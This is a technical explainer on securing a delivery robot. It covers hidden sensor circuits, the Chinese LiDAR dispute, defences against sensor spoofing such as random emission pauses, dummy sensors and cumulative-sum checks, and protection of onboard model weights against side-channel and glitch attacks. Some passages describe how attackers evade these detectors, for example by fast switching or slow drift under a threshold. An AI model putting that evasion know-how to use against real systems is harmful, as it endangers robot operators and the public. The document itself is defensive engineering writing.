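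The experiments show that the principle works, but not that anyone could hide these circuits in a delivery robot's sensors. The team built most of the circuits on separate boards, but fitted one into a microphone module, where it occupied about 6 by 2 millimetres. None of the 14 sensors was a camera, LiDAR or satellite receiver. The inclination sensors, which are analogue accelerometers, were the closest to the delivery robot's parts. A board assembler could not access the analogue signal inside a single-chip digital IMU, so the attacker would have to alter the chip's design or manufacture.

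### What acceptance tests miss

A buyer usually checks that a new sensor measures the right quantity accurately over its normal range. An altered temperature sensor that is 1% off will pass if the specification allows 5%. The same test won't reveal that a bright light makes the sensor report a constant value, because testers don't normally shine lights at temperature sensors. If the trigger must last several seconds, a brief test won't activate the implanted circuit even with the right signal.

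Broader tests help only up to a point. Suppose an assessor tries four kinds of signal, each at 100 frequencies and 10 strengths, for 10 seconds at a time. The 4,000 tests take about 11 hours for each sensor. If the circuit responds only to two of these signals in the correct order, testing all 16 million possible pairs would take about ten years.

Comparing a sensor electrically with a trusted sample may reveal an added monitoring circuit, because the extra parts can change the sensor's impedance, its opposition to alternating current. The comparison is less likely to reveal a small change to an existing part. Power use may deserve more attention than Wang and colleagues give it. The power use of the two altered inclination sensors differed from that of normal ones by about 16%, although the team considers this hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Comparing sensors under identical,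 constant conditions would remove some of that variation, but it still requires at least one sensor the assessor has good reason to trust.

### The dispute over Chinese LiDAR

Concern about hidden weaknesses has become a trade issue because Chinese manufacturers now sell LiDARs, which once cost tens of thousands of dollars, for a few hundred. Gizmodo's *U.S. Government Lab Reportedly Probing Chinese Lidar Security Risks* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that the US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory is examining the security of Chinese-made LiDARs. TechCrunch cited two unnamed sources, who said that one or more companies in the electric and autonomous vehicle industry were paying for the review. The laboratory declined to discuss the project, and the review is not in itself evidence of a flaw.

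Lawmakers and security officials worry that Chinese LiDAR sensors could send sensitive data to China or let someone disable vehicles remotely. CarSifu's *Chinese lidar sensors pose hacking risk to US defence equipment, says report* describes an argument by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, that the advanced processors in LiDARs could conceal malicious code and that Chinese law can force companies to cooperate with the state. The argument is about opportunity and motive, and the article doesn't report that anyone has found such code in a LiDAR.

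| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A stranger's laser can hide objects from a LiDAR | demonstrated on several models |
| A hidden circuit can make a sensor respond to an outside trigger | demonstrated on prototypes of 14 simpler sensors |
| A LiDAR could conceal malicious code or circuits | plausible from its design |
| Chinese manufacturers have hidden such weaknesses in their LiDARs | suspicion |
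| Someone could disable many vehicles at once | suspicion |

A LiDAR's country of manufacture is also a poor guide to how well it resists attacks by outsiders. The XT32, which resisted removal attacks best in Sato and colleagues' first tests, is made by Hesai, one of the Chinese companies at the centre of the dispute.

US rules already treat military and civilian buyers differently. Section 164 of the 2025 defence authorisation act restricts the Defense Department's use and purchase of LiDAR from certain foreign companies, and sUAS News' *Section 164 Is Here* (2026) says it took effect on 30 June 2026. Begeek's *Le lidar chinois s’impose dans l’automobile américaine, mais à quel prix ?* (2026) reports that LiDAR remains largely legal in civilian cars, although the United States restricts some other Chinese vehicle technology. The proposed SAFE LiDAR Act would go further and ban LiDAR from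 companies based in or controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Cosponsors the SAFE LiDAR Act*.

Hesai is also contesting its place on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged Chinese military ties, which it denies having. On 18 August 2026, a US appeals court ruled that the Pentagon had violated Hesai's right to due process by listing it without first disclosing the unclassified evidence or letting the company respond. Eastmoney's *禾赛科技赢得美国国防部1260H清单诉讼上诉* (2026), which relays Hesai's account, says the Pentagon must now correct the procedure. As described there, the ruling doesn't settle whether the ties exist. CSIS's *Mapping a Trade Tool Kit for National and Economic Security* warns that such links are often murky and that unsupported conjecture can raise tensions without improving security.

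The operator of a delivery robot can test its LiDAR for some signs of tampering. A LiDAR needs a connection to the onboard computer but not to the internet, so the assessor can block internet access and record what the sensor tries to send over several weeks of normal trips. The assessor should also check who can change the LiDAR's firmware and whether it accepts unsigned updates. These tests can expose unwanted communication, but they can't rule out a circuit that stays inactive until a particular flash of light triggers it.

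## Choosing defences for sensors and control

A defence can act before interference enters a sensor, while the sensor takes its reading, when software compares the reading with other information, or after an alarm. *SoK: Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bulusu, 2025) argues that no single mechanism is enough. For example, a controller that tolerates noise may still fail when readings arrive late, and a check on the robot's software does not protect against a false satellite signal. An operator therefore needs to combine defences within the limits of the robot's budget, battery and processor.

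### What each defence covers and costs

Xiao and colleagues rated 15 defences against attacks that use sound, lasers, radiated EMI or conducted EMI. These eight matter most for a robot.

| Defence | Signals covered | Cost | Loss of usability | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliasing at the ADC | all four | low | low | low |
| Better filters | all four | medium | medium | high |
| Power supply that rejects ripples | both kinds of EMI | low | low | medium |
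| Shielding | all four | medium | medium | medium |
| Random timing or sampling | all four | low | medium | low |
| Anomaly detection | all four | medium | medium | high |
| Redundant sensors | all but conducted EMI | high | high | high |
| Data recovery | all four | medium | low | medium |

The ratings are expert judgements, and "all four" means only that some version of the defence exists for each signal. For example, metal foil that blocks radio waves lets sound through. The comparison leaves out signals that a sensor accepts by design, such as false LiDAR echoes and counterfeit satellite signals. Filters can't remove these, so the cheapest defences in the table don't protect the delivery robot against some of its main threats.

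The choice of defence also depends on who can install it. Only a sensor's manufacturer can change its filters or its ADC, so an operator can use those rows when choosing a sensor but not afterwards. But an operator can add shielding, power filters and most software checks to a finished robot.

### Blocking the signal

Shielding forces an attacker to use more power or come closer. That may be enough to stop radio attacks that already work only at short range, but not a laser with far more power than the attack needs.

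Power filters are better value because one filter at the charging inlet protects every sensor from interference on the dock's cable. The voltage regulators then weaken whatever gets through the filter. A regulator with 60 decibels of ripple rejection reduces a one-volt ripple to one millivolt, but regulators usually reject fast ripples less well than slow ones, so an assessor should measure rejection at several frequencies.

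Blocking interference also trades off against sensor performance. Xiao and colleagues note that a more sensitive sensor detects weak signals using less power but also responds to weaker interference.

### Silencing a sensor at random moments

An active sensor, such as a LiDAR or some magnetic wheel encoders, emits energy and measures what comes back. If it stops emitting, the returning signal should stop too. Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*, turned this into a defence called PyCRA. It works in five steps:

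1. The sensor picks a random moment and switches off its emission.
2. A model of the sensor predicts how its own signal should fade.
3. The sensor subtracts this prediction from what it receives. The difference is the residual.
4. If the average squared residual exceeds a threshold, the sensor raises an alarm.
5. The sensor switches its emission back on.

The prediction matters because a sensor's own signal takes time to fade. In one experiment it took 35 milliseconds, while the attacker's signal disappeared in 2. Comparing the measured signal with the model's prediction gave a large residual during those 2 milliseconds, revealing an attack that the fading signal would otherwise have hidden.

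An attacker who knows the defence will watch for the silence and stop transmitting. This takes a reaction delay, τ, because no circuit can switch off instantly. Suppose the sensor takes a sample every Tₛ seconds and the silence begins just after one of them. The next sample comes Tₛ later, so the attacker escapes if

τ < Tₛ.

Because sensor readings are noisy, one odd sample is weak evidence of an attack. When Shoukry's team sampled a magnetic wheel encoder 10,000 times a second, it could reliably detect an attack only when the attacker's delay was 500 to 700 microseconds, or five to seven samples. At 30,000 samples a second, a delay of 100 to 200 microseconds was enough. In the team's survey, commercial coils strong enough for such an attack had delays well over 200 microseconds, so the method suits magnetic encoders.

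Light sources switch much faster. In *Sampling Race*, Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) added PyCRA to the optical sensor that counts drops in a medical infusion pump, then bypassed it completely with a cheap microcontroller and a few simple components. KAIST's *Sampling Race* notes give the attacker's delay as 2.8 microseconds and the sensor's sampling interval as 5 microseconds, so the false signal could disappear between two samples. A sensor that sampled a million times a second would have sampled it two or three times. The attacker's delay has a physical minimum, but a sensor may still sample too slowly to detect it.

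PyCRA can also make the end of each silence harder to notice by resuming the sensor's emission at a lower strength and returning it to full strength later. An attacker who restarts too early transmits into the silence and reveals the attack, while one who waits leaves the sensor with clean readings until the attack resumes. Cutting the emission to a third of its strength makes an attacker take nine times as long to detect it. An attacker with a 1% chance of restarting too early at each silence has at least a 63% chance of doing so within 100 silences. But according to KAIST, an attacker who reacts within one sampling interval can defeat this technique as well.

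A LiDAR could in principle use the same idea by skipping 1% of its pulses and checking for signals during the gaps. In an attacked sector that normally receives 1,000 pulses per turn, it would skip about ten every tenth of a second. The gaps should reveal high-frequency removal, which fires without waiting for the LiDAR's pulses. They would not reveal an attacker who copies each pulse on arrival, because there would be no pulse to copy. They would also miss a mirror phantom, which would disappear during the gaps as a real object does.

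### Checking for interference with a dummy sensor

A passive sensor, such as a microphone or thermometer, emits no signal that can be switched off. *Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Actuator Systems* credits Zhang and Rasmussen with the alternative of switching the sensor itself off in a secret pattern. While the sensor is off, its output should drop to a known level, and any remaining signal must have entered through the wiring. If the sensor is randomly on or off in each of 20 time slots, an attacker has about a one in a million chance of guessing the pattern. The robot loses readings while the sensor is off, and the check can miss attacks that use sound or light on the transducer, because a switched-off transducer may produce no signal.

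A dummy sensor avoids these gaps. In *Transduction Shield*, Tu, Tida and colleagues (2021) placed a second circuit beside the real sensor, with similar wiring and amplifiers but no working transducer. The dummy can't measure pressure or sound, so its output stays constant unless interference reaches it. When the output changes, the software can subtract that change from the real reading.

In the team's own attack on a tyre pump, a 4-watt transmitter 20 centimetres away lowered the pressure reading from 28.5 to 17.5 psi. A perfectly matched dummy would show the same 11 psi drop, and adding it back would restore the correct reading. A dummy that picked up only 90% of the interference would leave an error of 1.1 psi. The team tested the defence on force sensors and microphones, where it reduced the errors and let a voice recognition system recognise the real command again.

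Matching a dummy to the real sensor is much harder for complex sensors. *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (2021) estimates that adding a dummy would double a camera sensor's size and price, and the dummy might still pick up different frequencies from the real sensor. Dummy sensors make more sense for a gripper's analogue force sensors than for the delivery robot's cameras.

### Comparing readings with a prediction

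Software can also look for readings that contradict the robot's expected movement. A control invariant is a relation between a vehicle's commands and its movement that holds while the vehicle works normally. For example, the delivery robot should move 15 centimetres in a tenth of a second when its command is to drive straight ahead at 1.5 metres a second.

Software can detect attacks by calculating a vehicle's expected state, comparing it with the observed one, and raising an alarm if the differences in a monitoring window add up to more than a threshold (Usama, 2018, *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles with Control Invariants*). Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, applied such checks to eleven vehicles, including drones and a ground rover. The checks detected attacks on sensors, motor signals and control settings, and needed very little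 processing.

A cumulative sum is a simple way to add them up:

Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + |rₖ| − b).

Here rₖ is the latest residual and b is an allowance for ordinary error. The sum falls towards zero while residuals are smaller than b, and the alarm sounds when the sum exceeds a threshold h.

Suppose the delivery robot predicts its turning rate from its wheel commands and compares it with the gyroscope ten times a second. Residuals are normally below 1 degree a second, so the operator sets b = 1. A bump against a kerb makes the wheels slip and produces residuals of 3, 3 and 2 before they return to normal. Ignoring noise, two possible thresholds give these results:

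| Event | Residual (degrees a second) | Alarm with h = 4 | Alarm with h = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerb | 3, 3, 2 | false alarm after 0.3 s | none; the sum peaks at 5 |
| Strong false turn | 5 | after 0.2 s | after 0.3 s |
| Weak false turn | 1.5 | after 0.9 s | after 1.7 s |
| Slow false drift | 0.9 | never | never |

The higher threshold avoids the false alarm but takes almost twice as long to detect the weak false turn. Neither threshold detects the slow drift, because each residual is smaller than the allowance. Uncorrected, that drift would put the robot about 1.2 metres off course within 10 seconds.

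The formula also gives a limit on what an attacker can do without being detected. If no alarm has sounded after n comparisons, the residuals can't add up to more than h + n·b. Each comparison covers a tenth of a second, so the false heading change is at most (h + n·b)/10 degrees. After 10 seconds, that is 10.4 degrees with the lower threshold and 10.8 with the higher one, so lowering the threshold hardly restricts a patient attacker. Lowering the allowance would restrict the attacker more, but if worn tyres caused a steady residual of 0.6, an allowance of 0.5 would eventually produce a false alarm on every trip.

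Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2018) demonstrated this weakness in *Out of Control* by attacking a real drone and a real rover protected by detectors of this kind. The detectors missed the attacks, which could make a vehicle crash or end up far from its target. A better model leaves less room for such attacks because its ordinary errors are smaller. Xiao and colleagues describe later work that replaced linear invariants with nonlinear ones. Even with a better model, the robot needs an outside reference, such as a mapped landmark, to notice an error that builds up slowly enough.

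### Identical and different sensors

A second sensor of the same type protects well against random breakdowns, since two healthy parts seldom fail together, but poorly against an attacker whose signal affects both, as sound does with two IMUs of the same model. Sensors of different types are safer because one signal rarely corrupts both readings. For example, sound that shakes a gyroscope doesn't change a wheel encoder's count, and a fake satellite signal doesn't move a landmark in the camera image.

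Conducted EMI defeats both arrangements. Sensors on one robot usually share a battery and a ground connection, so a disturbance on the power line can reach all of them at once. Their readings may shift by different amounts, which would reveal that something is wrong, but the robot would have no clean reading to use instead. The robot needs a filter where the cable enters and, ideally, separate regulators for the sensors it compares, because adding sensors on the same supply doesn't fix the problem.

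The number of sources also matters. With three, the robot can outvote one false source, but not two that agree. This protection weakens quickly as the share of false sources grows. In simulations in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, the error in recovered positions was 0.31 metres when 25% of participants were hostile and 2.27 metres when 50% were.

Redundancy is expensive partly because it requires redesign. Xiao and colleagues point out that adding an IMU to a drone means changing both the circuit board and the flight software. They suggest building several transducers with different resonant frequencies into one accelerometer, so that a single tone leaves at least one unaffected.

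### Recovering a usable reading

After detecting a false reading, the robot still has to move or stop safely without it. PyCRA can sometimes recover the true value. A spoofed wheel encoder receives two frequencies, one from the wheel and one from the attacker. When the sensor stops emitting, the wheel's frequency fades as predicted but the attacker's lingers, so the software can discard the attacker's. In more than 90 experiments, identifying the false frequency usually required 10 to 15 milliseconds of lingering signal, far longer than detecting the attack. If the attacker stops transmitting sooner, the software may therefore detect the attack but be unable to correct the reading.

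Another approach replaces the suspect sensor with a prediction, called a virtual sensor. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone with two controllers. The normal controller flies the mission, and a recovery controller takes over after an alarm to steer the drone towards a safe state. In the paper's example, false GPS data makes the drone descend, and the recovery controller uses predicted altitudes to bring it back up. This controller reached the safe range more often than two earlier methods, even when predictions replaced every sensor, and did slightly better when it kept using the unaffected ones.

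Virtual sensors are useful only briefly because their errors grow. If the delivery robot's predicted speed is off by 2% and its predicted heading by 2 degrees, its estimated position will be wrong by about 40 centimetres after 10 metres. That is accurate enough for a controlled stop but not for finishing a delivery. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues also note that someone must define the safe destinations in advance. They propose letting a language model choose a landing place from the camera image, with a separate check that the choice is safe and reachable, but they have not yet evaluated this.

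An outside reference allows longer recovery. In the swarm simulations, a false satellite drift of only 1 centimetre a second caused a position error of 3.6 metres over 400 seconds. Recovery based on trusted anchors kept the error to about half a metre. A cumulative sum can miss drift this slow, so the result supports using landmarks, although the simulation relied on trustworthy anchors.

Two other studies report high success rates for narrower tasks. In *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (2026), a small vehicle that had lost the line it was following found it again in 86.6% of 119 cases, in a median time of 3.26 seconds. It failed when obstacles kept hiding the line, when it had strayed too far from its stored positions, or when errors in its estimated movement led it the wrong way. No attack caused these losses, but an attacker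 could deliberately prolong any of the three conditions. *TRACER* (2026) triggered recovery in all ten test episodes of each of six cyberattacks on adaptive cruise control. That result doesn't show how well the vehicles then drove, and the attacks didn't target sensor hardware.

### Continue, slow down or stop

At its full speed of 1.5 metres a second, the delivery robot would travel almost 5 metres in the 3.26 seconds that the line-following vehicle typically needed. It should therefore slow down before looking for a better reading. Slowing to 0.5 metres a second cuts its stopping distance from 1.2 metres to 23 centimetres.

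A robot that stopped at every alarm would be useless. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (2025) simulated detectors of different quality. The best caught 95% of attacks and raised false alarms 5% of the time, which at one check a second means 180 false alarms an hour. If the robot slowed down at the first alarm but stopped only after three in a row, false stops would fall to about one every two hours. The first three checks of an attack would still trigger a stop 86% of the time. These figures assume errors are independent. A long stretch of cobblestones could cause many false alarms in a row, so the operator has to check the rule on real routes.

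The response also depends on which sensors still work.

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| Satellite position is suspect; camera and LiDAR work | continue at 0.5 m/s using landmarks, and alert the operator |
| Camera or LiDAR is suspect; the other works | continue at 0.5 m/s to a safe waiting place, then stop |
| Camera and LiDAR are both suspect | stop |
| Gyroscope and wheels disagree | slow down and compare both with the camera; stop if that settles nothing |
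| Any of these while crossing a road | clear the road slowly if one obstacle sensor works; otherwise stop and alert the operator |

An attacker can exploit this caution by triggering alarms to strand the robot or make it easier to steal, but for a slow ground robot that is usually better than a collision. The robot should return to full speed only after a period of consistent readings. Without a similar grace period, the line-following vehicle kept switching in and out of recovery.

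### A set of defences for the delivery robot

The ranked threats and the costs above lead to six choices.

| Defence | Reason for choosing it | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Slow and stop responses, tied to every alarm | detection is useless without them | attackers can cause delays |
| Camera blinding check, and braking if either camera or LiDAR detects an obstacle | addresses the top-ranked threat in software | unnecessary stops |
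| LiDAR with random timing, plus checks for speckle and mirrors | adds little cost when buying a new LiDAR | some hidden objects |
| Receiver that authenticates Galileo, plus mapped landmarks | resists forged messages and exposes slow drift | jamming; places without landmarks |
| Cumulative sum on gyroscope, wheel speeds and commands | uses existing sensors | drift below the allowance |
| Filter at the charging inlet and a sensor check before leaving the dock | protects all sensors from one cable | radiated interference |

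If the company can afford only some of these defences, those in the first two rows should come first. They need no new sensors, and with them a blinded camera causes a delay instead of a possible collision. The company needs the independent speed limit and the directly wired emergency stop whichever defences it chooses, because they work even when all six miss an attack.

Some defences that work well elsewhere aren't worth adding here. A second IMU of the same model would add little protection against sound attacks, which are a low priority for a ground robot that can check its IMU against its wheel motion. Dummy circuits are impractical for the robot's cameras. The company can't add random pauses to the pulses of a finished LiDAR, but it can ask suppliers whether their units check for incoming light between pulses. Shielding the whole robot would add weight and heat to protect against radio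 attacks that rarely work beyond arm's length.

For the company's drone, a tested recovery controller and a second IMU with a different resonant frequency would move to the top of the list, because a drone can't stop safely in the air and sound is a joint top threat.

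## Protecting the onboard model and its computer

The defences for sensors and control work only if the onboard computer runs the right software with the right weights. Protecting that computer involves keeping its secrets safe and its results correct, which require different measures.

### What to protect, and for how long

| Asset | How long protection must last | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | until newer models make it worthless | secure boot, locked debug ports, encrypted storage |
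| Weights in use | the same | masking, shuffling, noise |
| Users' images | years, if they show homes or faces | early deletion, encryption |
| Correct computation | whenever the robot moves | error-correcting memory, weight checks, glitch detectors |

Devices that use encryption can change their keys regularly, which limits how many traces an attacker can record for each key. Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues (2021), in *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks*, point out that neural network weights usually aren't changed in this way. A delivery robot that runs its network ten times a second produces 864,000 traces a day, all with the same weights. The manufacturer could send out retrained weights every month, but a thief who kept the robot offline would still have the old ones.

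A model loses value as better ones appear, so its protection doesn't have to last forever. At ten runs a second, an attacker who needs a million traces can record them in about 28 hours. Recording a billion would take more than three years, and by then the model may no longer be worth stealing.

### Masking

Masking splits a secret number into random shares and computes on each share separately. To mask a weight of 5 in 8-bit arithmetic, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 255, the chip picks a random first share and chooses the second so that the two add up to 5.

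| | First share | Second share | Sum after wrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, first run | 200 | 61 | 5 |
| Multiplied by 3 | 88 | 183 | 15 |
| Weight, second run | 17 | 244 | 5 |
| Multiplied by 3 | 51 | 220 | 15 |

Both runs give the correct product, 15, although the chip never handles the number 5. Each share on its own is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 255, so an attacker who measures the power drawn while the chip processes one share learns nothing about the weight.

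A network's linear layers only multiply and add, and both operations can be done on shares. In *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks*, Athanasiou, Wahl and colleagues (2022) split both the inputs and the weights into two shares, so each multiplication becomes four. But a single fresh random number protects a neuron's whole weighted sum, however many inputs the neuron has.

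Activation functions are harder. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the chip has to determine whether a number is negative, and neither share reveals this on its own. For example, in signed 8-bit arithmetic, 88 and 183 add up to 15, while 88 and 153 add up to 241, which stands for −15. Adding the shares would expose the secret, so the chip has to convert them into a different kind of share that gives access to the sign bit, convert the result back, and multiply it by the original number. This uses five fresh random numbers for each ReLU, which normally takes one comparison.

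This masking method slowed fully connected networks by a factor of about five and image networks by a factor of two to three. It also requires fixed-point numbers, because splitting floating-point numbers loses precision. Athanasiou and colleagues proved their operations secure against an attacker who uses one moment of each trace. An attacker can still combine two moments, one for each share, though the noise at both makes this much harder. The team measured leakage only on a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs.

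Engineers can also build masking into a chip. *MaskedNet* (2019), the first masked hardware for running neural networks, took 2.8 times as long as an unprotected design and used 2.3 times the area. Dubey's later design masked a whole network with one-bit weights, which multiplied the product of area and delay by 4.7. A reduced version halved that product but showed leakage after 270,000 traces, while the full version showed no such leakage after millions.

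MIT News' *Toward a stronger defense of personal data* describes a protected chip whose hidden information could not be recovered from two million power traces, while about 1,000 were enough on an unprotected version. The protected chip used 5.5 times the power and 1.6 times the area, and its designers had not yet extended the approach to electromagnetic emissions.

### Noise and shuffling

Noise and shuffling make the secret harder to find in the traces but don't remove it. The number of traces an attacker needs is roughly proportional to 1/ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the measured power draw and the power draw predicted for the correct weight.

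When noise already dominates the traces, doubling its amplitude halves ρ and quadruples the number of traces an attack needs. An attack that needed 100,000 traces then needs 400,000, which take 11 hours to record on the delivery robot instead of just under three. Noise alone is therefore a weak defence. It works much better with masking, because the attacker has to combine two shares that are both noisy. Doubling the noise amplitude then multiplies the number of traces needed by about 16.

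Shuffling changes the order of a neuron's multiplications on every run. With N multiplications, the one the attacker wants happens at a given moment in only one run out of N. The correlation at that moment falls by a factor of N, so the attacker needs about N² times as many traces. If the attacker adds up the power over all N moments, the increase is only about N times.

Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues (2025), in *Make Shuffling Great Again*, tested shuffling, which randomizes the order of operations, on a microcontroller running a small network whose first neurons each had seven inputs. A few hundred traces were enough to recover a weight from the unprotected network, but 50,000 were not enough when shuffling was used. The protected network took only 4% to 10% longer to run. Earlier software shuffling had failed because the division used to choose the random order leaked that order, so this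 version avoids that division. Shuffling did not hide the network's architecture or the sign of the weight.

A later experiment suggests that the N² rule overestimates how many traces an attacker needs. In *Beyond TVLA*, Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026) attacked a shuffled neuron with 784 inputs, for which the rule predicts over 100 million traces. They recovered the weight's exponent, which gives its size to within a factor of two, from 50,000 traces. Their attack combined measurements from one moment near the start of the neuron's calculation and another near the end. Shuffling may hide less at the end, since the final sum is the same in any order.

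The result is narrow. Mikulec and colleagues attacked a single weight, assumed that it lay between −0.5 and 0.5, and tested values in steps of 0.0001, which left only 14 possible exponents. Still, the standard t-test stayed below its limit of 4.5 throughout one of their recordings, so passing the test does not prove that shuffling works.

Lower-overhead forms of randomness can fail. *Double Strike* (Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2026) broke a defence that randomly skips less important multiplications. The skips left visible patterns in the traces, which allowed the attack to recover 96% of the important weights it targeted.

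Shuffling the order of individual multiplications also requires a processor that does them one after another. The delivery robot's edge GPU does many at once, so its owner can't simply add this defence.

### Adding protection to an existing chip

Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, in *No TPU Left Behind* (2025, revised 2026), developed a defence for Google's Edge TPU that changes the model instead of the chip. They train several versions of each layer, and the computer picks one version of every layer at random for each run. A network with ten layers and three versions of each has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. Each batch of training data uses a random combination so that the versions work together in any combination. An extra term in the training objective pushes the versions' weights apart.

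The Edge TPU can't follow an instruction such as "if the random number is 2, use version B", so the program multiplies the chosen version by 1 and the others by 0, then adds the results. The defence is slow mainly because the chip has to compute every version in convolutional layers, which account for most of the computation in image networks, and then discard all but one.

Unlike masking, this method always computes with real, working weights. It relies on the variation between versions to act as noise. Kurian and colleagues approximate the t-score of a layer with two versions as

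t ≈ K / √(C·‖ΔW‖² + C₀),

where ‖ΔW‖ is the distance between the versions' weights, K is the leakage signal, C sets how strongly that distance adds variation, and C₀ covers the other noise. Versions that differ more give a lower score.

The team measured the leakage with the standard t-test. In a small network that recognises digits, two versions per layer reduced the second layer's highest score from 312 to 101. The first layer's score fell only from 155 to 152, because much of its leakage comes from the input, which this defence doesn't protect.

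A t-score grows with the square root of the number of traces, so after a fall from 312 to 101, an attacker needs about 9.5 times as many traces to see the same signal. That increase is useful, but far smaller than the one MIT's masked chip achieved. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) notes that the t-test can't measure how vulnerable a device is. The factor of 9.5 is therefore only a rough guide to the difficulty of extracting weights.

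With eight very different versions, most of the second layer's scores fell below 4.5, but its peak stayed slightly above that, and the first layer still reached 42. This test used 20,000 traces, and the earlier one used 100,000. A score of 4.5 at 20,000 traces would rise to about 10 at 100,000, so the second layer might well fail a longer test.

| Defence | Where it works | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
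| Masking in software (Athanasiou and colleagues) | ordinary processors | 2 to 5 times the running time | proof against single-moment attacks |
| Masking in hardware (MIT News) | new chips | 5.5 times the power, 1.6 times the area | traces needed rose from 1,000 to over 2 million |
| Shuffling (Puškáč and colleagues) | processors that multiply one step at a time | 4% to 10% more time | traces needed rose from hundreds to over 50,000 |
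| Random layer versions (Kurian and colleagues) | existing Edge TPUs | 2.6 to 5.6 times the running time | large drop in t-scores after the first layer |

The team also protected only the first two layers of EfficientNet, an image network, and its running time rose from 19.5 to 62 milliseconds. The delivery robot would travel about 6 centimetres during the extra delay. The protected network would still finish within the robot's 100-millisecond cycle. With the same proportional slowdown, a network that normally takes 40 milliseconds would need about 127 and exceed the cycle.

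### Locks that still matter after a theft

Side-channel defences don't protect the model if a thief can copy its file from the disk. Encrypted storage prevents this as long as the key isn't stored beside the file. If each robot has its own key, a thief who obtains one key can't read the images stored on the other robots. Separate keys protect the model less well, because every robot in the fleet carries the same network and a thief has to decrypt only one copy.

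The key must also be protected while the robot uses it. MIT News' *This tiny chip can safeguard user data while enabling efficient computing* describes a chip that derives its key from tiny manufacturing differences in its own memory cells. It keeps the model encrypted in external memory and decrypts only the pieces it needs, so a probe on the memory connection picks up only encrypted data. The chip also splits its data into shares. Millions of attempts to extract information from it failed, while about 5,000 samples were enough to extract information from an unprotected chip. Its designers warn that adding such security to a finished design is prohibitively expensive.

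Secure boot prevents a thief from starting the robot with software that requests the decrypted model. It should also reject old versions of the manufacturer's own software, because these have valid signatures and may contain known flaws. Locking the debug ports blocks the other easy way to access memory. Manufacturers can disable the ports permanently or, to keep repairs possible, require a separate cryptographic key for each robot. A well-timed glitch may still bypass secure boot or the debug lock.

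A trusted execution environment is a protected area of the processor whose memory the operating system can't read. On the computers used in robots, it usually covers part of the main processor but not the graphics processor that runs the neural network. It can hold the key that decrypts the model's weights and release it only to unaltered software, but the decrypted weights still have to leave the protected area before the robot can use them.

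In 2025, researchers used a device inserted between the processor and its memory to defeat encryption even on servers that encrypt all of a protected program's memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) treats such physical attacks as out of scope, while Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that secure enclaves are supposed to withstand physical access.

| Protection | What it prevents | What a thief with the robot can still try |
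|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage | reading a removed disk | making the robot decrypt the file |
| Secure boot | starting altered software | a glitch during the signature check |
| Locked debug ports | reading memory through a cable | a glitch that reopens the port |
| Trusted execution environment | theft of keys by a hacked operating system | reading the weights after decryption |

### Detecting corrupted weights and glitches

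Error-correcting memory typically adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data so that it can repair single flipped bits. Recent Rowhammer attacks bypassed this protection by flipping several bits in one block. Error-correcting memory also can't detect calculation errors, because it stores the wrong result with matching check bits.

A checksum on the weights can catch larger changes. The manufacturer calculates it from the correct model, and the robot recalculates it from the copy in memory. Checking only the file on the disk would miss corruption caused by a pulse while the weights load. A 32-bit checksum misses about one random change in 4 billion, but an attacker who controls several bits may find changes that leave the checksum the same. A cryptographic hash prevents this if the reference value is stored where the attacker can't change it.

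If the robot's model takes up 3 gigabytes and the computer can check 10 gigabytes a second, checking the whole model for corrupted weights takes 0.3 seconds, three times as long as a control cycle. Checking a hundredth of the model in each cycle adds only 3 milliseconds, but a full pass then takes 10 seconds. A corrupted weight would go unnoticed for 5 seconds on average, during which the robot would travel 7.5 metres. The robot should therefore check the whole model before it sets off and, while driving, check the weights that most affect steering more often than the rest.

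Neither method detects a glitch that disturbs one calculation and leaves the weights intact. An extra row in each weight matrix can help detect it. Suppose a layer has two rows of weights, (2, 1) and (3, 4), and the manufacturer adds their sum, (5, 5), as a third. For the input (1, 2), the rows give 4, 11 and 15, and the first two results add up to the third. If a glitch changes 11 to 27, the sum no longer matches. With floating-point numbers, the check has to allow for rounding, so it can miss small errors. It also doesn't cover activation functions.

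Glitch detectors are circuits that watch for abnormal voltages, clock ticks or pulses of light. Their detection rates are hard to compare because an attacker can vary a pulse's strength, length, timing and position, and a detector that catches 99% of one kind of pulse may miss nearly all of another. Banerjee, Juvekar and colleagues (2025), in *Writing a Good Security Paper for ISSCC (2025)*, a guide for a leading chip-design conference, ask designers to test either the full range of these settings or the worst-case attack by someone who knows the defence.

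Banerjee and colleagues also warn that false alarms make a device unreliable and that attackers may trigger the detector deliberately to disable the device. Even a very low false-alarm rate matters in a fleet. If a detector checks the supply 1,000 times a second and raises a false alarm once in a billion checks, a robot that works ten hours a day would have one false alarm about every four weeks. A fleet of 500 would have 18 a day. The rate could be higher in real conditions, because four wheel motors starting together can pull down the battery voltage much as a glitch does. A separate voltage regulator for the computer reduces this risk.

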